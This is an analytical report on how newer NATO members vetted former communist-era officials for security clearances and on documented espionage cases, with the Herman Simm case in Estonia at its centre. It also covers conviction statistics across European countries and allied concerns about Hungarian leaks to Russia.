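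Mojžiš said he had obstructed a contract for a new government data network. His office had found it unsafe to let a computer firm handle classified information on the network. He said Dzurinda privately asked him in early 2002 to change this finding so that the firm could keep the unclassified part of the work, worth 800 million crowns (€19.4 million). Dzurinda denied the allegations. Fila (2003), in *Recent scandals open a political Pandora's Box*, also reports the counter-charge that Mojžiš was too close to a rival firm. Mojžiš never filed a criminal complaint because he thought he could not prove his account.

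Former StB men may still have played a part in the affair. *SIS and NBÚ at war* (Pisárová, 2003) cites Jozef Majchrák, a security analyst, as saying that people might want Mojžiš gone because his office had refused them a clearance. Majchrák estimated that 10 per cent of the intelligence service were former StB agents.

American and British diplomats supported the National Security Office during the dispute, and the head of the NATO Office of Security visited Bratislava, according to RFE/RL (2003). *Jane's Intelligence Digest* claimed that NATO's Secretary General, George Robertson, had advised members to suspend ratification of Slovakia's entry, but NATO and Slovakia denied this. Slovakia joined on schedule in March 2004, when the vetting chief its allies had trusted was no longer in the post. Fila (2004) reported that month that investigators considered the secret group largely fictional.

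### Bulgaria: an adviser the allies did not want

Bulgaria's prime minister, Simeon Saxe-Coburg, wanted Brigo Asparuhov to advise him on security and co-ordinate the intelligence services. Asparuhov had worked for the communist State Security for 27 years and then run one of democratic Bulgaria's intelligence services from 1991 to 1997. In late September 2003 the US ambassador, James Pardew, said publicly that the appointment could "affect the image of Bulgaria among alliance members". The British ambassador sent the foreign ministry a formal note of concern.

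The United States also asked other allies to put pressure on Bulgaria. According to a leaked cable, U.S. Embassy Ankara's *Initial Turkish Response on Appointment of Asparukhov* (2003), a Turkish foreign ministry official said to an American diplomat in Ankara on 2 October that Bulgaria should be told it risked losing access to NATO's classified information. The official was speaking personally and warned that some in the Turkish government might see a direct approach to Bulgaria as meddling. A Bulgarian newspaper reported that Robertson had told Bulgaria's defence minister to keep sensitive papers away from Asparuhov if he got the job.

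Asparuhov withdrew on 15 October, a day after giving up his seat in parliament to take the post. It is hard to say how much the allies contributed to his withdrawal. Oxford Business Group's *Economic Update* (dated 2010 but written in October 2003) shows that the government was also in trouble at home. Parties on the left and right were threatening a vote of no confidence, two of the prime minister's own deputies had resigned over the appointment, and his popularity stood at about 10 per cent.

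### Who needed no vetting in Bulgaria

Asparuhov would have needed a clearance to serve as an adviser, but Bulgaria's *Law for the Protection of the Classified Information*, as it stood in 2004, exempted several groups from background checks, including the prime minister who chose him.

| Exempt office | What the holder may see |
|---|---|
| President, prime minister, speaker of parliament | Everything, for as long as they hold office |
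| Ministers and the cabinet's chief clerk | What they need to know within their own responsibilities |
| Members of parliament | What they need to know, by decision of parliament or a committee, or in a closed session |
| Judges, prosecutors, investigators and lawyers | What they need to know for the case in hand |

The original draft exempted only the president, the prime minister and the speaker. Parliament added the other exemptions in 2002, according to General Atanas Atanasov in *Will the State Security get access to the NATO secrets*. Atanasov had headed the National Security Service, which wrote the draft under the previous government, so he was defending his own service's work. He pointed out that some of the deputies who voted for the change had publicly opposed NATO and might have failed an honest check.

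Bulgaria's *Classified Information Protection Act* now also exempts the council that governs the judiciary, European prosecutors and the members of an anti-corruption commission. These exemptions mean that a person can fail vetting and still become a minister. An EU Reporter article hostile to the government of the day reported that Boyko Rashkov was serving as interior minister although the authorities had barred him in 2019 from accessing classified information for three years.

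Slovakia exempted even mayors from security checks. Mojžiš said the breadth of the country's list of exemptions was one of the three main things American officials asked him about when he visited the United States. He admired the Dutch practice, in which a future prime minister has nominees for minister checked informally before appointing them. Ministers can also volunteer for a check, as Jaroslav Naď, a later Slovak defence minister, did. He asked for a full check although his office gave him access automatically, according to the Slovak Ministry of Defence.

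### The refusals after Bulgaria joined

A few months after Bulgaria joined NATO in 2004, its State Commission on Information Security refused a security clearance to General Dimitur Georgiev, the commander of the air force. It had already refused Emil Vulev, the government's choice as ambassador to NATO, and General Pavlomir Kunchev, who was to represent Bulgaria at NATO's military headquarters in Mons. The commission's members were all Bulgarian, and it took full responsibility for the decisions.

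President Georgi Purvanov, who needed no vetting himself, spoke up for Georgiev. The chief of the general staff, Nikola Kolev, argued that Georgiev could stay in his post because he had lost access only to the highest level of secrets. The commission's chair, Tsveta Markova, replied that Georgiev had no access to NATO secrets at any level. She also told IWPR's *Bulgarian Top Brass Denied Access to NATO Secrets* that older NATO members also refused people access, and that only the publicity made Bulgaria unusual.

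The commission gave no reasons, so nobody outside it knows whether these men's past played a part. Bulgarian newspapers could only speculate about Georgiev's links to State Security. Markova said the main issue in such cases was "disloyalty to Bulgaria in the context of its NATO membership", a vague phrase. Valeri Rachev, of the Bulgarian military academy, thought that some senior officers simply could not meet new criteria, as had happened in Poland.

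The refusals are still the best evidence from these years that a new authority could act independently. It was only two years old when it refused a commander whom both the head of state and the head of the armed forces wanted to keep. It was also making many such decisions. In the second half of April 2005 it received 140 vetting files, 100 of them for NATO certificates, according to the State Commission on Information Security's *Status of the incoming background vetting files* (2005). But it kept its reasons secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a refusal was fair.

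### Hungary: the same question inside the alliance

Hungary joined NATO in 1999. In December 2007, its prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, appointed Sándor Laborc to head the counterintelligence service. Laborc had studied at the KGB's academy in Moscow from 1983 to 1989. Until 2002, Hungarian officials who had served in Moscow for more than a year could not rise above head of department. Parliament's national security committee debated the appointment for five hours and did not give Laborc a majority, but its vote was not binding.

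In January 2008, Hungary took its turn chairing the NATO committee in which the heads of members' secret services share intelligence, and Laborc became chair for the year. Some delegations had not known about his background. *KGB-Trained Hungarian Has NATO Role* (Dempsey, 2008) reports that diplomats said they could not block him, because NATO works by consensus and an objection would have meant questioning Hungary's prime minister about his appointee. One diplomat thought a single telephone call from the American ambassador would have been enough. Gyurcsány's office said that no ambassador had protested.

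The United States had lobbied allied capitals over Asparuhov, an adviser in Bulgaria, while that country was still waiting to join NATO. When Hungary, already a member, nominated Laborc, a graduate of the KGB's academy, to chair an intelligence committee, the American delegation declined to comment. The allies may have viewed Laborc more favourably than Asparuhov, but one would also expect this difference if their influence over a country fell sharply after it joined.

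Hungarian prosecutors later charged Laborc, his predecessor and the minister responsible for the services in an espionage case that also involved the owner of a security firm with Russian ties. In July 2013 a court gave Laborc a one-year suspended sentence, which was not final. A higher court quashed the verdicts in 2015 for procedural errors, and in September 2017 a court acquitted all the former officials in a binding ruling, according to XpatLoop's *Municipal Court Acquits Former Secret Service Leaders Of Espionage Charges* (2017). The party that had opposed Laborc's appointment while in opposition was in government throughout the trials.

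### Loyalty and blackmail

The allies' most obvious worry was that an officer trained to serve Moscow might still be serving it. Larry Watts gives some grounds for this in *Intelligence Reform in Europe's Emerging Democracies*, his 2004 article in the CIA's journal. Czechoslovakia's foreign intelligence branch kept working under KGB direction until the Soviet Union collapsed. The Slovak service sent officers to Moscow and took in Russian instructors until at least July 1996. Romania had broken with the KGB in the 1960s, yet its first post-communist head of foreign intelligence was a man whom a defector had already publicly exposed as a Soviet agent.

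These examples concern the early and mid-1990s. By 2003 there was more than a decade of an officer's conduct since the fall of communism to examine, and it was probably better evidence than where he had studied. Training in Moscow matters more if the officer kept visiting after 1989.

Everyone in Bulgaria knew that Asparuhov had served State Security, so Russia could not blackmail him by threatening to reveal it, though it might have known of particular acts that the public did not. The blackmail argument applies much better to secret informers. Romania's Securitate had about 700,000 of them, according to the head of the archive council, and an official who had hidden the fact that he informed on his colleagues would have a great deal to lose if exposed.

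Bulgaria's rules were weakest on this point. The law counted people as reliable if there was no evidence against them, including evidence that they could be blackmailed. But according to Atanasov, a regulation under the law allowed the security services to withhold information from the investigators if it would expose one of their helpers. A former informer could then pass because the service withheld what it knew about him, and he would still be open to blackmail by anyone else who knew. Atanasov also complained that officers in the services had to vet their own chiefs and report the results to them.

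### Old networks and organised crime

Dennis Deletant, a historian of the Securitate at University College London, told RFE/RL in 2002 that former officers in advisory posts might use what they learned for their own profit, because intelligence services are often the first to hear of business opportunities. Stephen Blackwell, of Britain's Royal United Services Institute, said in 2003 that NATO also feared links with organised crime, and that secrets might reach terrorist groups.

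This is a better reason for caution than an old oath to a state that no longer exists, since a network of former colleagues with shared business interests could last for decades. It also fits the American research on spies, in which money was a much more common motive than coercion. But it does not justify singling out former communist officers. The Slovak affair centred on accusations that both sides made about computer contracts, and its central figure was still at school or had only just left when communism ended. A check on unexplained wealth, which Bulgarian law required, would catch corrupt officials of any age.

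### The loss of skilled officers

Governments that kept the old officers said they could not manage without them. Watts agrees, because spying through human sources depends on personal relationships, and a service that dismisses all its old officers loses their sources too. Czechoslovakia removed almost all its StB officers from domestic intelligence and, by Watts's account, went without an effective service for six or seven years. It could take that risk because Western partners offered it security assurances that Bulgaria and Romania did not have.

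Removing former communist officers did deprive services of expertise, but Czechia still joined NATO in the first group, and the Baltic states, which built their services from nothing, received Western help sooner than Bulgaria and Romania did. The argument for keeping such officers is also stronger when they are hard to replace. A service might need years to replace an officer with sources in the Middle East or a cryptologist like the one Mojžiš kept, while a prime minister can find a security adviser more easily.

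### Years of good co-operation

Asparuhov said in his defence that he had worked with American and European services for six years, that they had rated the work as excellent, and that any foreign government could check this. This deserves some weight, because the allies had not complained about him in public during those years, and in his statement Pardew referred to Bulgaria's image and credibility but not to anything Asparuhov had done.

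Good co-operation is weak evidence of loyalty, however, because a spy has every reason to co-operate well. Western services had learned this from their own staff. In May 1993 the United States and Romania held a meeting of the Black Sea countries' intelligence services. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer chairing it, accused his Romanian co-host of breaking into his briefcase. The quarrel set relations between the two services back by several years, and Romania's reputation suffered partly because of the accusation. The Americans later exposed Ames as a spy for Moscow, along with Harold Nicholson, who had been the CIA's chief in Bucharest from 1990 to 1992.

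### Files in the hands of rivals

Asparuhov blamed his troubles on political opponents at home, and others in his position often had some grounds for similar claims. In Slovakia, staff of the National Security Office discovered in September 2003 that the prime minister had a classified file on their director, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Intelligence files on NBÚ boss found in PM's repository* (2003). They said the intelligence service had illegally passed on his vetting results. A prosecutor dropped the case in October after finding that the file was the service's own report, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Prosecution in case of alleged NBÚ information leak stopped* (2003). Even if the prosecutor was right, the intelligence service had compiled a report on the man who decided which of its officers could see secrets, and the prime minister had used it to remove him.

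Officers had destroyed, stolen or sold many of the old secret-police files. Virgil Măgureanu, the first director of Romania's new domestic service, illegally published part of his own file in 1992, and the file and its microfilm copy then disappeared from the archive. Watts writes that false charges of collaboration circulated against two Polish leaders and a Romanian president.

These disputes show that vetting needs a body that neither the government nor the intelligence services can easily dismiss or supply with selected papers. Slovakia had created such a body to satisfy NATO, but Dzurinda removed its head in about two months. The disputes don't show that any particular accusation was false, since a rival may leak a true document and an accused man can call any document a smear.

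### Lustration or clearance?

Several countries had already tried a broader remedy, lustration laws, which barred former communist officials and secret-police collaborators from listed public posts or made their past public. *A comparative study of lustration in Central and Eastern Europe* (Maierean, 2013) finds that Czechia had the strongest form of lustration, Poland and Hungary had weaker forms, and Romania had none despite repeated attempts. The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, wrote in 1996 that lustration was meant to protect new democracies and should not be used as punishment.

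| | Lustration | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What was this person's role under communism? | Will this person protect secrets now? |
| People covered | Holders of, or candidates for, listed public posts | Anyone whose work requires classified information |
| Main evidence | Secret-police files | Questionnaires, police and financial records, interviews, old files where they exist |
| Result | Exclusion from the post, or exposure | No access to secrets, and often the loss of the job |
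| Later checks | Usually none | Renewal every five or ten years, with aftercare |

Lustration has the advantage of a fixed rule. If the law bars every former StB officer, a minister cannot easily make an exception for a friend, and investigators need not guess at anyone's loyalty. But the rule treats a cryptologist the same as a torturer, and it misses anyone whose file was burned. Clearance lets officials weigh each case, but it leaves more room for pressure and for the kind of secret reasoning Georgiev faced.

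Governments also applied the first screenings unevenly. The figures below come from Watts.

| Country | Officers found fit for the new services in 1990 | Former communist officers in domestic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, then Czechia | 66 per cent | 14 per cent in 1991, later 4 per cent |
| Poland | 42 per cent | Over 90 per cent in 1990, 50 per cent in 1998 |
| Romania | 27 per cent, after a further cut | 60 per cent in 1990, 15 per cent in 2003 |
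| Hungary | No formal review | Still dominant in 2003 |
| Bulgaria | No formal review | Still dominant in 2003 |

Even where reviews were strict, the old officers stayed in charge at first because there were so few others to replace them. Many of those who failed found work in ministries that did no vetting. These figures also leave out foreign and military intelligence, where reviews were rarer. In Poland, only two or three of about 1,000 foreign intelligence officers failed.

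The numbers are unreliable. Watts writes that the Slovak service relied almost entirely on former StB staff for ten years after 1993, whereas in 2003 Majchrák estimated their share at 10 per cent. Watts also says that Romania removed all Securitate officers from military intelligence straight after the revolution, which is hard to reconcile with the nine whom journalists named there in 2002.

Watts concludes that vetting for NATO clearances worked better than lustration. The national security authorities had adopted NATO's procedures, and NATO officials oversaw the process. He argues that the alliance never asked for the removal of every communist-era officer. In his view, it objected to those who had abused human rights, worked against NATO or were of doubtful allegiance, and people who wanted to cripple the services exaggerated its demands. Watts was advising the Romanian government on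 intelligence when he wrote this, and Romania had good reason to favour that interpretation. He also doesn't say how many people the authorities wrongly cleared or refused.

Deletant was more cautious. He had seen Poland, Czechia and Hungary pass laws that seemed sound as written and then have difficulty applying them. The Slovak dispute began the following year, under a law that Slovakia had written to meet NATO's requirements.

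Later scholarship has not settled whether lustration did more good than harm. Maierean explains the differences between countries by how pervasive the secret police had been, how communism ended and whether politicians promoted lustration. If that is right, a country's choice depended much more on its history than on any estimate of who might leak secrets. Security clearance protects secrets better because it assesses people's present circumstances and also covers those with no communist past. Romania's measure of May 2002 mixed the two by using a test suited to judging past crimes to decide who could be trusted with NATO's plans.

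### Did any of these men leak?

No public evidence links any of the men in these disputes to a leak of NATO secrets. Asparuhov never took up the post, Bulgaria's commission refused the two generals and the ambassador, and the Hungarian courts acquitted Laborc. An unnamed Western European diplomat told Dempsey that anything the allies shared with Bulgaria inside NATO "went straight to Moscow", but gave no example.

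The men whom vetting or protest kept away from secrets had little to leak, so the absence of leaks from them does not show whether they could have been trusted. Allies may also have protected themselves by sharing less. Dempsey reports that military attachés in Bulgaria's delegation did not receive clearance for some intelligence after the country joined, and that diplomats expected some governments to withhold intelligence while Laborc was chairman. A service that discovers a leak may also prefer to feed the culprit false papers rather than arrest him.

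Twenty years without a public exposure is weak evidence that none of these services contained a senior Russian agent with access to NATO papers. If, to use invented figures, there was a 10 per cent chance that one of them did, and a one in five chance that the public would have learned of such an agent by now, the lack of an exposure would lower the first chance only to about 8 per cent. It would be much stronger evidence if exposure were likely, but nobody knows how many spies go undetected. Herman Simm, the Estonian official who betrayed NATO's secrets to Russia, did not figure in any of these disputes.

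## Did cleared officials betray the secrets they were trusted with?

Some did. In the most damaging known case, Herman Simm spied for Russia while running Estonia's national security authority from 2004 to 2006. NATO requires every member to have such an office. The Estonian Security Police, which arrested Simm, published the fullest public record of his career in its *Annual Review 2008*. *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010) adds material from NATO's classified report on the damage.

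### From Soviet policeman to keeper of secrets

Simm joined the militia, the ordinary Soviet police, in 1966, when he was 19, and became a colonel in 1990. According to the Security Police, his rank came from the militia and he was a KGB informant, though newspapers often describe him as a former KGB colonel. From 1985 he helped the KGB watch foreigners in Estonia, largely on his own initiative.

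In May 1990 Simm organised the defence of the seat of government in Tallinn against communist hardliners, which made him a hero of the independence movement. He became head of the national police in December 1994 but lost the job in May 1995 amid accusations of corruption, which he denied.

That summer Valeri Zentsov, a former KGB officer, recruited Simm for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Simm later said Zentsov had approached him on a trip to Tunisia and threatened to reveal his KGB past. The Security Police reject the blackmail story. They think he accepted at once because he was bitter about his dismissal and wanted money and recognition, and they doubt he would have served Russia for so long under threat. NATO's investigators thought he might never have stopped working for Moscow.

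Simm joined the defence ministry on 3 August 1995 and received access to top secret papers on 29 November. At the time, the law gave the Security Police ten days to check an applicant, and they had no KGB lists of agents to consult because none had remained in Estonia.

Simm was already collecting secrets for Russia when he received his top secret access, according to the Security Police's own dates. They write that Russia had not yet recruited him at the time of his check, which may be true of a check before his appointment. Later checks also found nothing.

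### What he gave Russia

Investigators could prove that Simm had collected at least 386 classified documents for the SVR.

| Classification | Estonian secrets | Secrets from other states and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 4 | 82 |
| Confidential | 1 | 247 |
| Secret | 19 | 33 |
| Total | 24 | 362 |

Foreign governments and organisations such as NATO had supplied 94 per cent of these documents, so they bore most of the loss. Simm also collected at least 2,908 papers that Estonia had marked for internal use only. The true totals are probably higher. Schmid and Ulrich report that NATO believed he had handed over thousands of its documents.

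Russia was mainly interested in encryption. NATO's report concluded that Simm had betrayed details of how the alliance installs, maintains, buys and uses its cryptographic systems, and that this left the alliance more exposed to cyberattacks. In 2006 he attended a NATO counter-espionage conference in the Dutch town of Brunssum, where the organisers gave participants a CD with the names of all known and suspected Russian spies in NATO and details of double agents. Simm passed the CD to the SVR, which paid him a €5,000 bonus.

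Simm's regular pay was about €1,000 a month. From 2001 his handler was Sergei Yakovlev, an SVR officer posing as a Portuguese citizen. Simm photographed documents with a digital camera, hid the memory cards in a pill box with a false bottom, and delivered them on business trips and holidays around Europe. Yakovlev told him that Russia had made him a major general, but admitted at their last meeting that the rank and the medals had never existed.

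### The post that membership created

Simm had been in charge of protecting the defence ministry's secrets since August 1996, so he helped build the system with which Estonia qualified for NATO. NATO's experts examined that system before accession and found that it met their requirements. On 1 June 2004, two months after Estonia joined, Simm became head of the ministry's security department and of the national security authority.

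The entry condition had created a very useful post for a Russian spy. Classified papers from NATO and the EU reached Estonia through Simm's office, which also issued the certificates that let Estonian officials read them. The office had to tell NATO if one of the alliance's documents went missing. Simm could ask candidates for certificates up to 60 questions, including about their weaknesses for cars, women and alcohol. Investigators found that he had also gathered personal data that could help Russia recruit other Estonians.

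Before Estonia prepared for membership, a spy in its defence ministry would have had mainly Estonian secrets to sell. The requirement for a single authority was still reasonable, since separate systems in a dozen ministries would have given Russia more ways in. But it concentrated access in one office and, because the country is small, in one man, Simm. Inspectors can check whether a registry's log is complete and its safes are locked. The Security Police describe Simm as careful, punctual and demanding, so he would have done well in such an inspection.

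### How investigators caught him

Accounts differ on how Simm first came under suspicion. The Baltic Times' *Informant sentenced to twelve years* (2009) reports that the investigation began after he met a known Russian agent. According to the Warsaw Institute, a Polish think tank, one of his own handlers led Western services to him. Neither account credits a registry check, a NATO inspection or a renewal of his clearance.

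The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008 and put Simm under surveillance, with help from the FBI and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. Simm had also been a paid source for the BND. On 16 September Yakovlev broke the SVR's rules by calling Simm's mobile phone to cancel a meeting, and the police recorded the call. They arrested Simm three days later outside a shopping centre. They also detained his wife, but prosecutors later dropped her case for lack of evidence.

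On 25 February 2009 a court sentenced Simm under a plea agreement to twelve and a half years in prison, out of a maximum of fifteen, and ordered him to pay 20 million kroons (about €1.3 million) in damages. The agreement spared Estonia a long trial, in which more people would have needed clearances to see the evidence. In December 2019 another court found him eligible for parole, according to the Associated Press (2019).

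NATO and the EU sent teams supervised by an American officer to Tallinn to assess the damage, according to Fox News' *Russian Spy in NATO May Have Passed U.S. Missile Shield Secrets*. NATO's 141-page report called Simm the spy "most damaging in Alliance history". In 2009 NATO retaliated by withdrawing two Russian diplomats' accreditation to its headquarters. Estonia kept its access to the alliance's secrets.

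### Spies from older members

NATO had lost secrets through its older members long before Estonia joined. Rainer Rupp, a West German on NATO's staff, passed its documents to East Germany for years, and investigators identified him only after that state collapsed. The table compares Simm with four more recent cases. German prosecutors have accused Carsten L. of treason, and his row is based on their allegations and press reports.

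| Person | Access | Motive | Time undetected | What exposed the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman Simm, Estonia | Top secret | Grievance, recognition and money | 13 years | A meeting with a known agent, or a lead from a handler |
| Pierre-Henri Bunel, French major at NATO headquarters | NATO's plans for bombing Yugoslavia | Disputed | A few months in 1998 | French counter-intelligence; the first lead is unclear |
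| Frederico Carvalhão Gil, Portuguese intelligence officer | NATO and EU papers | Money | Unclear | Surveillance that followed him to a meeting in Rome in 2016 |
| Jack Teixeira, US Air National Guard | Top Secret | A wish to impress online friends | About a year, to April 2023 | The documents spread across the internet |
| Carsten L., BND officer | Highly classified German intelligence | Money, perhaps with political resentment | A few months in 2022 | An allied service reportedly found BND material in Russian hands |

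Bunel gave the plans to a Yugoslav official in Brussels in the months before the Kosovo war. He said French intelligence had ordered him to convince Belgrade that NATO's threats were serious. The French authorities denied giving such an order. A military court in Paris convicted him in December 2001 and sentenced him to five years in prison, three of them suspended.

Italian police arrested Carvalhão Gil in a Rome café with an SVR officer. In 2018, a Portuguese court sentenced Carvalhão Gil to seven years and four months in prison. Teixeira, who was 21 when the FBI arrested him, had posted secrets about the war in Ukraine to a chat group on Discord. He pleaded guilty, and a US court sentenced him to fifteen years in prison in November 2024.

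The case of Carsten L. most resembles Simm's. The BND had reportedly put him in charge of vetting its own staff shortly before his arrest in December 2022. His trial opened in Berlin a year later.

Sweden, NATO's newest member, convicted a former IT consultant to its armed forces of attempted espionage in July 2026. According to ThreatCluster's *Swedish IT Specialist Convicted for Attempted Espionage for Russia* (2026), the Stockholm court ordered compulsory psychiatric treatment for the 34-year-old because he had a severe mental disorder. Little is publicly known about his clearance or how investigators found him. Checks on loyalty and debts cover only some of the reasons a person might approach a foreign service, and an illness like his may be another.

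### Did new members leak more than old ones?

Conviction figures seem at first to show that they did. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's study *Spies Among Us* (2026) examined 70 people convicted of espionage in 20 European countries between 2008 and 2024. Russia was behind 47 of the cases, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. A summary by Breached.company gives the countries with the most convictions:

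| Country | Convictions, 2008-2024 | Joined NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 19 | 2004 |
| Germany | 8 | 1955 |
| North Macedonia | 8 | 2020 |
| Lithuania | 7 | 2004 |
| Latvia | 6 | 2004 |

The three Baltic states account for 32 of the 70 convictions, although they have only about six million people. Estonia has convicted about 150 times as many spies per head as Germany. An earlier Swedish data set shows a similar pattern. Between 2010 and 2021, nearly two-thirds of cases in which EU citizens passed information to foreign services occurred in the Baltic states and Poland, according to PISM, a Polish research institute.

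But a spy appears in these figures only if a security service finds the person, prosecutors bring a case and a court convicts. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country has ten spies, catches five, and prosecutes and convicts all five. Another has 40 spies, catches four, and prosecutes and convicts only one. Judged by convictions, the second country would look five times safer, even though it has four times as many spies.

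Sweden convicted no spies for two decades, according to *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024). Prosecutors had to give the defence copies of their evidence, which could reveal more intelligence to a suspect, so the authorities sometimes thought it safer not to prosecute. Sweden then changed its policy and procedure, and several cases followed from 2021.

In January 2023 a Stockholm court convicted two brothers of spying for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. One of them had worked for both Sweden's security service and its military intelligence service. The brothers had spied for ten years, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023). Much of their spying therefore took place while Sweden's conviction count was zero.

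Estonia took the opposite approach, pursuing spies aggressively and publicising their trials. ICDS's *Russia’s Espionage in Estonia* (2019), from an Estonian think tank, counted 20 convictions there since 2009 and very few in larger NATO countries where Russian operations had come to light. It credits good laws, skilled investigators and the will to use them. The Record's *Estonia sentences Russian professor to six years in prison for espionage* reports that Estonia's prosecutor general helped to write an ICDS analysis that drew this conclusion. The conclusion was therefore partly a judgement on the prosecutor general's own work, although the Swedish example also supports it.

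The figures also depend on what researchers count. ICDS found more Estonian convictions by 2019 than the Swedish study found by 2024, so the two must have used different definitions. Jonsson (2024) found in *Espionage by Europeans* that espionage laws and court outcomes vary widely across Europe.

Many of the convictions also did not involve cleared officials. Nearly half of the 70 cases involved people with security clearances, according to Breached.company. Others involved people who had photographed ports or railways. At least some of North Macedonia's eight belonged to a spy ring from 2014, six years before the country joined NATO. In 2025 Estonia detained a record 16 people on suspicion of working with Russian intelligence, most of them civilians without access to secrets, according to Odessa Journal's *Estonia reports record detentions of suspected Russian intelligence collaborators*.

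Russia probably puts more effort into spying in the Baltic states than in a country like Portugal. The Baltic states border Russia, and many residents have relatives there. Estonian officials said that Russian espionage grew after the three countries joined NATO and the EU in 2004, according to The Moscow Times (2012). To find out whether new members leak more than older ones, researchers would need the number of cleared officials in each country and the number of spies among them, including those who haven't been caught. The known cases show only that both new and older members had serious leaks.

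### Which safeguards failed?

Initial vetting was the best chance to stop Simm and Teixeira. Simm had just lost a senior job amid corruption accusations, which gave him a grievance and a need for money, and a ten-day check was too short to examine this properly. Teixeira's school had suspended him over remarks about weapons, and the local police had refused him a firearms licence, but he still got a Top Secret clearance. Bunel and Carvalhão Gil had served for many years, so a check at the start of their careers was of little use.

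Aftercare, the monitoring of people once they have been cleared, failed in most of the long-running cases. Simm met his two handlers about 30 times, and nobody connected his travel with his access to classified information. Aleksei Dressen, an official in Estonia's Security Police, first had contact with Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, in 1998 and did not appear in court until 2012.

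Deniss Metsavas, an Estonian officer, spied for the GRU for more than ten years before his conviction, according to The Moscow Times' *Two Estonians Convicted of Spying for Russia* (2019). Russian intelligence had trapped him with an invented accusation of rape. Few of the American spies whom researchers have studied were coerced, but an officer who is coerced needs to know that he can report the threat without losing everything. Since 2022, notices at the Estonian border have invited people whom Russia has recruited to contact the security service. Arnold Sinisalu, the service's former head, told Fitzwilliam in an interview that several have done so.

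The need-to-know rule failed most plainly with Teixeira, who maintained computer networks and had no reason to read intelligence about Ukraine. His superiors noticed him taking notes on it and told him to stop, but left his access in place. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people. Estonia made a similar mistake when Simm left the national security authority in November 2006 and became an adviser to the ministry. He kept his top secret access for another 18 months. The rule could not have stopped Bunel, whose work required him to know the bombing plans.

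Better computer controls might have caught Teixeira early, because his searches ranged far outside his job. They would have worked less well against Simm, whose searches would have looked normal for a head of security. A ban on copying to memory sticks would have slowed him down, but he could still have photographed paper documents.

Simm's case also exposed a gap these safeguards don't cover. He managed the clearances and the registries, so the people best placed to notice something odd worked for him. Estonia needed someone outside the defence ministry to examine its head of security as closely as he examined everyone else.

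## What can allies do when the government itself is the suspected leak?

NATO and the EU leave each state to vet its own officials, report its own leaks and punish those responsible. Estonia could arrest Herman Simm under this system because its government wanted him caught. The system works badly if the allies suspect the ministers themselves, because the police, prosecutors and national security authority who should investigate work for the suspects.

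Hungary, a member of both NATO and the EU, is the best-documented case. Viktor Orbán, its prime minister from 2010 to 2026, kept close ties with Russia. Several allies came to assume that anything they told his government might reach Russia.

### Suspicions before 2026

Hungary had trouble keeping Russian hackers out of its government networks long before anyone publicly accused its ministers. According to *Putin's hackers gained full access to Hungary's foreign ministry networks*, an investigation by the Hungarian news outlet Direkt36, Russian hackers infected the foreign ministry's whole network in the early 2010s. At the time, Hungary's national security authority had a skilled cyber-defence centre, which uncovered a Russian operation against several countries and helped NATO partners stop it. In November 2014 the government dismissed the authority's head and put the agency under the interior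 ministry. A few months later it laid off the centre's staff.

By the second half of 2021 the hackers were back and had entered the encrypted network that the foreign ministry used for restricted and confidential material. Direkt36 based its reporting mainly on former officials and internal ministry cables. The ministry replied that it paid no attention to "campaign lies".

Hackers can steal information from a ministry even if its minister is loyal, so allies had a reason to share less classified information with Hungary even if they trusted its government. But the foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, did little to reassure them. On 30 December 2021 he accepted Russia's Order of Friendship in Moscow from the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. According to Direkt36, Szijjártó knew by then that Russian intelligence had broken into his ministry's systems.

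The earliest reported attempt to keep Hungary out of a NATO meeting dates from 2019, but the evidence for it is thin. On 24 March 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told reporters that Lithuania had asked for Hungary's exclusion because it suspected that the Hungarian delegation would pass highly confidential information to Moscow. *Tusk on Budapest leaks to Moscow* (Galka Reczko, 2026) quotes him as adding "if I remember correctly". In 2019 Tusk chaired the meetings of EU leaders and had no seat in NATO, so he probably heard of the request second-hand. *Lithuania warned in 2019 that Hungary posed NATO and EU leak risk* (Erling, 2026) reports that Vytautas Leskevicius, Lithuania's ambassador to NATO at the time, did not recall it. Not long before the reported request, Lithuania and Hungary had signed an agreement to protect each other's classified information. L24, a Lithuanian news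 site, reports that Szijjártó signed it himself.

The evidence for 2023 is better. Gabrielius Landsbergis, then Lithuania's foreign minister, later said that while preparing for that year's NATO summit in Vilnius, Lithuania tried not to include Hungarian representatives in meetings on sensitive questions. He also said that a NATO member had raised concerns in 2024 about Hungarian leaks from alliance meetings, but he called them "guesses". Lithuania had therefore begun trying to exclude Hungary from sensitive meetings before it received that warning.

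By June 2024 the practice had spread, according to an unnamed NATO official quoted in *Goulash*, a newsletter on Central European politics (Panyi, 2024). Hungary was receiving less intelligence, both from individual allies and through NATO's central channels. Other members shared the rest in groups that Hungarian officials mostly didn't know existed. A former deputy head of another EU country's intelligence agency told Panyi that the problem was Hungary's political leadership. Even if foreign services trusted Hungary's senior intelligence officers, anything shared with them might end up in a report to Orbán. Better vetting of these officers could not have solved this, because their job includes informing the prime minister.

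### What Szijjártó admitted, and what remains alleged

On the weekend of 21 March 2026, three weeks before a Hungarian election, *The Washington Post* reported that Hungary's foreign minister, Szijjártó, regularly rang his Russian counterpart, Lavrov, during breaks in EU meetings to tell him what the ministers had discussed. Szijjártó dismissed this as "fake news". The following Monday he told a campaign rally that he did talk to the Russian, American, Turkish, Israeli and Serbian foreign ministers "before and after" EU meetings. He argued that EU decisions on energy, cars and security affect Hungary's relations with these countries (Zsiros, 2026, *Hungarian foreign minister admits calling Russia's Lavrov 'before and after'*). He denied breaking any security rules and said that ministers discuss no secrets at these meetings.

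Orbán ordered his justice minister to investigate the "wiretapping" of a member of the government. Hallam (2026) writes in *EU reacts to 'concerning' report of Hungarian leak to Russia* that the newspaper had not mentioned any wiretapping.

Szijjártó admitted to less than was alleged. Moscow learns what the EU has decided from a call after a meeting, but a call during a break is more damaging because Russia can still try to influence the decision.

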